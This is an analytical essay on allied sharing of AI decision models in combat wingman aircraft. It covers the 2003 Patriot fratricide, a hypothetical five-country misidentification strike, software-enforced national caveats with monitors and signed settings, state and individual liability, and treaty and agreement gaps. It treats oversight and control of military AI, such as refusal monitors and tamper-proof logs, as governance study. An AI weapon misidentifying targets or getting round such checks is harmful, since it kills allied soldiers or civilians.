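Ruzic, in Small Wars Journal, describes the 2003 failure as that of one battery's identification system and warns that today every unit with the same AI model would repeat it. He probably makes the older case sound more isolated than it was. The criteria for identifying missiles were generic, so other batteries presumably had them too. Four coalition partners had also deployed 22 Patriot units beside up to 40 American ones, though it is unclear from the public summaries whether they used the same settings.

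He is right that sharing a model would make the aftermath harder. In 2003 the battery, its crew, their rules and the software were all American, so Britain knew which government to approach. With a shared model, Britain might find the same fault in its own wingmen and have to ground them while mourning its aircrew. It might also have supplied some of the data behind the error.

False confirmation like that near Karbala would also be harder to spot, because matching reports from an American wingman and a Dutch one look like the judgements of two countries, even if both aircraft carry the same model.

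Friendly fire between partners can happen without a shared model. Kuwaiti air defences mistakenly shot down three American F-15Es on 1 March 2026, US time, and all six crew members survived, according to CENTCOM's *Three U.S. F-15s Involved in Friendly Fire Incident in Kuwait; Pilots Safe* (2026). Air & Space Forces Magazine's *Kuwaiti F/A-18 Aircraft Suspected of Shooting Down US F-15s* reports that people familiar with the matter suspected at least one Kuwaiti fighter was involved. CENTCOM would not comment during the investigation. Kuwait acknowledged the incident quickly, which was easier because its own aircraft or missiles had shot down the jets.

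### One strike and five countries

Suppose a fighter pilot from country A directs a wingman that belongs to country B. A company in country C supplied the wingman's decision model, and engineers retrained it with radar recordings from country D. The wingman detects an air defence radar and classifies it as hostile.

B lets its aircraft attack a ground target only if two sources have identified it. A second wingman with the same model agrees with the first, and the software counts this as the second source. The pilot has 20 seconds to decide and approves the shot. The missile kills four soldiers from country E, an ally. Investigators later find that every recording of this type of radar in D's data came from an enemy unit.

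#### Who was in command?

NATO countries divide command into several levels. Full command covers everything from discipline to maintenance, and a country never gives it to foreigners. Operational control lets a coalition commander use a unit for particular missions. Tactical control covers the detailed direction of the unit's movements. B would therefore keep full command of the wingman and give operational control to the coalition's air commander, who would give A's pilot tactical control for the flight.

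Tactical control does not by itself settle who may approve firing B's missile. If the agreement doesn't mention this, A and B may each believe they hold the right. The 2003 command structure had a similar division. An air operations centre in Saudi Arabia had tactical control of all air defence, while the land commander in Kuwait had operational command of the US Army's batteries. The battery that shot down the Tornado had only a weak link to its own battalion.

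The pilot also has to consider two sets of rules of engagement, the orders that specify when forces may use their weapons. A's rules bind the pilot, and B's rules limit the aircraft. The usual solution is to follow the stricter rule on each point, which works only if the pilot knows both.

Self-defence needs separate rules. The Patriot crew had no general permission to shoot at aircraft but had permission to protect themselves, and the British board concluded that these rules were not robust enough. A wingman has no crew, so the partners could forbid it to fire in its own defence, or let it fire only at missiles already approaching it. They would lose more wingmen but would remove one cause of this kind of mistake.

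### Writing a national caveat into software

B's demand for two sources is a national caveat, a limit that one country places on what its forces or equipment may do in a coalition. Allies have traditionally enforced caveats through a "red card holder", an officer at the coalition's headquarters who can veto the use of their own country's aircraft. A veto by phone may take minutes, but a wingman over a moving target has only seconds to act, so much of what the officer would check has to be programmed into the aircraft before take-off.

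B would go about it roughly like this:

1. Its lawyers and operators rewrite the caveat as conditions that a computer can check.
2. Engineers put the conditions in a settings file, separate from the decision model, which a monitor reads before it allows a manoeuvre or a shot.
3. B's testers try orders that should pass and orders that should fail, especially ones close to the limit.
4. B signs the file with its own key, so that neither A nor the supplier can change it unnoticed.
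5. In flight, the wingman refuses orders that break the caveat, tells the pilot that a national limit applies, and records the refusal.

Some caveats translate into code much better than others:

| Caveat | How the aircraft can check it | Where the check can fail |
|---|---|---|
| Do not cross a border | Compare its position with a stored map | Jamming can falsify the position |
| Do not let a weapon cross the border | Predict the missile's path before release | The missile may chase a turning target |
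| Do not attack ground targets | Keep weapons locked for such tasks | Someone must decide whether a parked aircraft counts |
| Require two sources for a target | Count the reports | Copies of one model are not independent |
| Do not cause excessive civilian harm | No fixed rule can settle this | A person must judge each case |

The first two rows are easy to confuse. If B limits only the aircraft's position, a wingman 30 kilometres from the border can still fire across it with a missile that flies 60 kilometres.

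The supplier can check that the code matches the written conditions, but only B can check that those conditions match what its government meant. In the example, the code worked as written, and the mistake was in the definition of a source. A better caveat would have required identification by a different model or by a person with separate information.

B's own testers should therefore write the tests, ideally before they see the supplier's code. If the caveats come down to eight yes-or-no conditions, the team can try all 256 combinations. It can do this even if the supplier keeps the code secret, although outside tests may miss an undisclosed condition. The team can't test every possible radar image, so even a perfectly coded caveat can fail if the recognition model misidentifies the target. A's pilots should join the tests because they need to learn to recognise a refusal. The team should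 rerun the tests after each release.

Governments may want to keep their caveats secret, because an enemy who knew that B's aircraft never fire within 20 kilometres of a border could shelter there. B could give the coalition's planners the full list and let the wingman report only "national limit" in flight. The pilot would then know that the wingman was working properly but might not know which order to try next.

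### Which states are responsible?

The general rules on state responsibility are set out in articles that the International Law Commission, a UN body of legal experts, finished in 2001. International courts treat many of the articles as established law, although they aren't a treaty. A state is responsible when conduct attributable to it breaks one of its international obligations. It need not have intended the harm, unless the obligation requires intent.

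The attack is easy to attribute to A because the pilot is a member of its armed forces, but it is harder to show that A breached an obligation. The law of armed conflict mainly protects civilians, prisoners and the wounded, and it doesn't generally prohibit a mistaken attack on allied soldiers. E might rely on another obligation, such as an agreement about foreign troops on its territory, but many of these agreements waive claims between allies. The four deaths may therefore create no international responsibility. The result would be the same if a human had misread the radar without AI.

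Now suppose the missile also killed civilians. States have to take feasible precautions to verify their targets and limit civilian harm, so the other countries' roles would matter more:

| Country | Probable position | What could change it |
|---|---|---|
| A, which sent the pilot | Responsible if the pilot or planners failed to take feasible precautions | Evidence that they acted reasonably on what they knew |
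| B, which owns the wingman | Responsible for its own failures, such as a poor weapons review | Knowledge that the model misidentified such targets |
| C, home of the supplier | Not responsible for a private company's ordinary work | Proof that the government directed that work |
| D, which gave the recordings | Probably not responsible | Proof that it knew how its recordings would contribute to an unlawful attack |

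Article 16, on aid or assistance, is the obvious basis for a claim against B, C or D. The assisting state must know the circumstances of the wrongful act, and the act must be one that would also be wrongful if that state committed it. The commission's commentary adds that the state must give the help with a view to facilitating the act. Lending a wingman for a lawful mission or sending recordings for training will rarely meet that standard.

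B might argue under Article 6 that it had put its personnel at A's disposal, making A responsible for what they did. According to the commentary, Article 6 applies only if the personnel act under the direction and control of the borrowing state rather than their own. The argument would probably fail because B's officers maintained the aircraft and set its caveats under B's orders. The wingman itself is equipment, and lending it doesn't transfer responsibility for B's mistakes.

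If several states are responsible for the same wrongful act, Article 47 lets the injured state claim against each of them. The injured state can't recover more than its total loss, and states that pay can seek contributions from the others. But the article gives no formula for dividing the compensation among the responsible states.

Under these rules, a state that knows about a fault is in a worse legal position than one that doesn't, so its lawyers may prefer that it not ask too many questions about an ally's model. A duty to share test results would partly correct this incentive, because a government that withheld its results would break the agreement.

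### Who could be punished or sued?

A's pilot probably hasn't committed a war crime. Under the Rome Statute, which governs the International Criminal Court, most war crimes require intent and knowledge, and an honest mistake about the target usually rules out both. Commanders can be liable for crimes by their subordinates that they knew or should have known about, but this doctrine requires a crime committed by a person, and a model's wrong output isn't one.

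National military law covers more conduct, because it can punish carelessness and disobedience. In April 2002 an American F-16 pilot bombed Canadian soldiers training near Kandahar, killing four. He said he had acted in self-defence. The US Air Force found him guilty of dereliction of duty, reprimanded him and took about $5,700 of his pay. The Patriot crew that shot down the Tornado had followed their procedures, and Central Command found nothing to punish. The position of A's pilot looks closer to the Patriot crew's, provided the approval followed A's rules.

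B could claim against the supplier under its contract if the supplier had promised a certain error rate or a quick correction. Suppliers usually cap such liability, and the cap may be small compared with the cost of a serious accident. If B bought the wingman through the US government's arms sales system, its contract would be with the US government. The standard terms require the buyer to protect the US government from claims over deaths and injuries.

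Families would have more trouble in American courts. In *Boyle v. United Technologies* (1988), the US Supreme Court protected military contractors from some claims over design defects. The protection applies only if the government approved reasonably precise specifications, the equipment met them, and the supplier warned of dangers that it knew about and the government didn't. This test is hard to apply to a trained model, because a government approves performance requirements but nobody specifies the millions of parameters. A court might therefore give a model supplier less protection than it would give the maker of a helicopter door. The warning requirement still gives suppliers a good reason to report faults.

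Another immunity may protect the supplier anyway. In 1988 the cruiser USS *Vincennes*, which used the computerised Aegis combat system, shot down an Iranian airliner and killed 290 people. In *Koohi v. United States* (1992), an appeal court dismissed claims by victims' families against the government and the makers of Aegis, because the case arose from combat. The same reasoning could block a claim over a wingman's model.

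### Do shared models create a "responsibility gap"?

The philosopher Andreas Matthias popularised the term "responsibility gap" in 2004. He argued that the makers and users of a learning machine may be unable to predict or control its behaviour well enough to deserve blame for it, and that the machine can't deserve blame either. Robert Sparrow applied a similar argument to autonomous weapons in 2007. Sharing a model appears to make the problem worse, since each party understands only part of the system. D knows where its recordings came from, the supplier knows how it trained the model, B knows its settings, and A knows what the pilot saw.

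Governments usually reply that existing law assigns responsibility. The *Rolling text* (2025), a draft by the UN's Group of Governmental Experts on lethal autonomous weapons (GGE on LAWS), says that responsibility can't pass to machines. Under the draft, states and individuals remain answerable for their decisions throughout a weapon's life, and weapons must operate under a responsible chain of human command.

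The reply is largely convincing for states, since A can't avoid responsibility for its pilot's unlawful attack by pointing to software from C. It is less convincing for individuals, because each person in the example may have acted reasonably on the information available, and a fair court might acquit them all. This can also happen without AI. Patriot's criteria were hand-written and a human crew fired, yet the crew's own military found nobody at fault.

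The problem that sharing adds is mostly one of evidence. If one air force had labelled the recordings, trained the model and set the caveat, an investigator could show that it had all the information it needed to prevent the accident. When four countries divide the work, no single government holds all of that information. Each can truthfully say it did not know enough, so rules that depend on knowledge or negligence apply to fewer of them.

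The term "responsibility gap" seems too broad here. A state in the coalition answers for the attack, but there may be no individual who deserves punishment, and somebody needs the power to correct the model. The allies can't make an innocent pilot guilty by treaty, but they can ensure that somebody receives each warning and has a duty to act on it.

### What existing arrangements cover

#### The Australian F-35s

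The closest working arrangement is the "interfly" agreement under which American pilots have flown Australian F-35s. Trevithick quotes General Schneider as stressing that the Americans weren't exchange pilots, who normally spend a long posting inside the host air force. Schneider also acknowledged that lending the jets carried some risk for Australia.

The agreement shows that a government can trust an ally's line pilots with a very expensive aircraft. It also already covers shared code in a loose sense, since US and Australian F-35s have a good deal of software in common. But a pilot in the aircraft makes the decisions. The public accounts describe exercises and don't specify who would pay for a lost jet or who could authorise a shot in combat.

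#### The 2023 declaration

The United States launched the Political Declaration on Responsible Military Use of Artificial Intelligence and Autonomy in February 2023. Wang reported that 45 other countries joined that November, including Australia, Britain, Canada, France, Germany, Japan, the Netherlands, Singapore and South Korea. Akin Gump's *State Department Hosts Inaugural Plenary Meeting on Responsible Military Use of AI* (2024) puts the total at 54 states by March 2024.

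The Lieber Institute's *The Political Declaration on Responsible Military Use of Artificial Intelligence and Autonomy* quotes the declaration, which isn't legally binding, as calling for accountable use within a responsible human chain of command. The declaration's ten measures cover subjects such as legal reviews, testing, training and the ability to deactivate a system. Each applies to a state's own military, and none covers a model that several states operate together.

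#### The REAIM summit of February 2026

Support was weaker at the third summit on Responsible AI in the Military Domain (REAIM), in A Coruña, Spain. Only 35 of the 85 countries present signed the declaration at the time, according to Dawn's *US, China opt out of joint declaration on AI use in military*. The Spanish foreign ministry's page for the *A Coruña Declaration* (2026) later listed 45, while the previous summit's document had more than 60 supporters. The declaration was also the first REAIM document that neither the United States nor China signed, according to RSIS (2026), a Singaporean institute.

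Australia, Britain, Japan, the Netherlands and Singapore all endorsed the document, but the United States, which supplies or influences much of the mission autonomy in their wingmen, did not. The 20 principles include human responsibility, clear chains of command and sharing information about national oversight "where consistent with national security". The information-sharing principle comes closest to what allies with a common model need, but its exception would let a partner withhold almost anything.

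#### The UN weapons convention

The 128 parties to the Convention on Certain Conventional Weapons make decisions by consensus. The convention's expert group adopted a final report on 4 September 2026, its chair said in a UN transcript. The report's possible elements for future rules include continued human responsibility for the use of force, according to Világgazdaság's *Megállapodtak a „gyilkos robotokról” szóló ENSZ-tárgyalások folytatásáról* (2026).

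At the review conference in Geneva, which ended on 21 November, the parties agreed to develop an instrument within two years but left open whether it would bind them. About 100 countries wanted binding rules, and the United States, Russia and Israel opposed them, according to Reuters' *Nations agree to UN talks aiming to regulate 'killer robots' by 2028*. Allies were on both sides, with Belgium, a NATO member, among the seven countries that had proposed negotiations on a rulebook, according to CNA's *Nations at UN talks on AI killer robots agree to more talks*. News' *UN sees progress on autonomous weapons regulation despite lack of binding treaty* (2026) reports that the Red Cross called the outcome a missed opportunity, while the UN's disarmament chief said a binding treaty was still possible.

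Even a binding version might not cover today's wingmen. The December 2025 draft describes a lethal autonomous weapon as one that can identify, select and engage a target without human intervention in those tasks. A wingman that needs a pilot's approval for each shot seems to fall outside this description. A software update that let it choose and attack targets within preset limits could bring it inside, because the draft doesn't exclude a system just because humans set its target parameters.

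The draft bans the transfer of weapons that can't be used lawfully and encourages states to exchange their practices on legal reviews. It also requires each state to have internal procedures for investigating incidents that may break the law of war. It doesn't cover models shared between allies, joint investigations or warnings to other users. Some participants in the talks wanted to restore earlier wording on traceability, according to Reaching Critical Will's *CCW Report*. Allies would need traceability to find out whose data caused an error.

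| Arrangement | United States taking part? | Legal force | Nearest provision to shared models |
|---|---|---|---|
| Interfly agreement with Australia | Yes | Agreement between air forces, terms not public | Permission to fly an ally's F-35 |
| 2023 political declaration | Yes | Not binding | Measures for each state's own systems |
| REAIM 2026 | No | Not binding | Exchange of information on oversight |
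| UN convention, November 2026 outcome | Yes, but opposed to binding rules | Undecided | Transfers and legal reviews, in the 2025 draft |

### The clauses an agreement needs

Allies who share a model will therefore have to write most of the rules themselves. The following terms would have helped in the example with five countries:

| Clause | A workable term | Effect in the example |
|---|---|---|
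| Authority to task | The order names the pilot, the period, the permitted tasks and whether they include firing | A and B know before take-off who may approve the shot |
| Right to refuse | The owner can refuse any task, in person or through software, without giving a reason in flight | B can require two different models to identify a ground target |
| Right to suspend | Each country can stop its own aircraft at once and must tell the others | B's other wingmen stop attacking this type of radar |
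| Access to logs | The pilot's, owner's and victim's countries get copies within a fixed time | E doesn't depend on A for its account of the attack |
| Joint investigation | One team, with members from every affected country and access to the supplier | Someone can connect D's recordings to B's caveat |
| Notice of defects | Partners and the supplier report suspected faults before they have proved the cause | D's engineers can warn the others about the recordings |
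| Compensation | A common fund pays first, and governments settle their shares later | The four families don't wait for an argument about fault |
| Withdrawal | A fixed notice period, with rules for data and software already in use | D can leave without grounding everybody's aircraft |

Logs deserve the most detail. Ruzic wants contracts to require records of sensor and model inputs that nobody can alter. If the aircraft also stores its exact configuration and any random numbers it used, investigators can replay the attack on a test computer. If the computer reproduces the decision, they can examine the model and its inputs. If it doesn't, they should look for a hardware fault or a gap in the log. They could then train a second version without D's recordings and see whether it makes the same mistake. The result would be better evidence than the four governments' opinions, but it wouldn't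 be conclusive, since retraining changes other things too.

The supplier will probably object that the logs expose its product, and A may not want to reveal how its pilots fight. A small joint team could examine the full records and give the governments a shorter report. Cooperation of this kind worked reasonably well in 2003, with far less preparation. The British board ran its inquiry in parallel with the US Army's, had access to American witnesses, and credited American help for much of its understanding of the accident.

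Partners have to warn each other quickly. White died 11 days after the Tornado crew, although the two misidentifications may have had different technical causes. The partners could require a warning within 24 hours of any suspected attack on friendly forces, describing the target type and conditions. To encourage early warnings, the agreement should state that a warning isn't an admission of fault and that other partners can't use it as evidence in a claim. A country that conceals a known fault should lose that protection.

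NATO's 1951 status-of-forces agreement is a useful starting point for compensation. Its members waive claims against each other for service personnel killed or injured on duty. When visiting forces from two countries harm civilians and the host country isn't at fault, each visiting country pays twice as much as the host. On a claim for €8 million, each visiting country would pay €3.2 million and the host €1.6 million. The treaty also divides the cost when nobody can establish whose forces caused the damage, which might well happen with a shared model.

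But the treaty deals with armed forces, so it would not make C's supplier or D's data laboratory pay. Its system for civilian claims also does not apply to war damage in a conflict that triggers NATO's mutual defence, which is when the wingmen would fly most. A common fund, with contributions based on flying hours, could fill both gaps. The Pentagon took more than 20 months to release its summary on the F/A-18, and a bereaved family should not have to wait that long for money.

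D can't withdraw its recordings from a trained model as easily as B can fly its wingmen home, because the supplier would have to retrain the model without them and the partners would have to test the result. A reasonable withdrawal clause would keep D's data out of future training but let the other partners keep using existing releases for, say, two years. They might want longer in wartime. D should still have to report faults in its recordings until the last of those releases leaves service.
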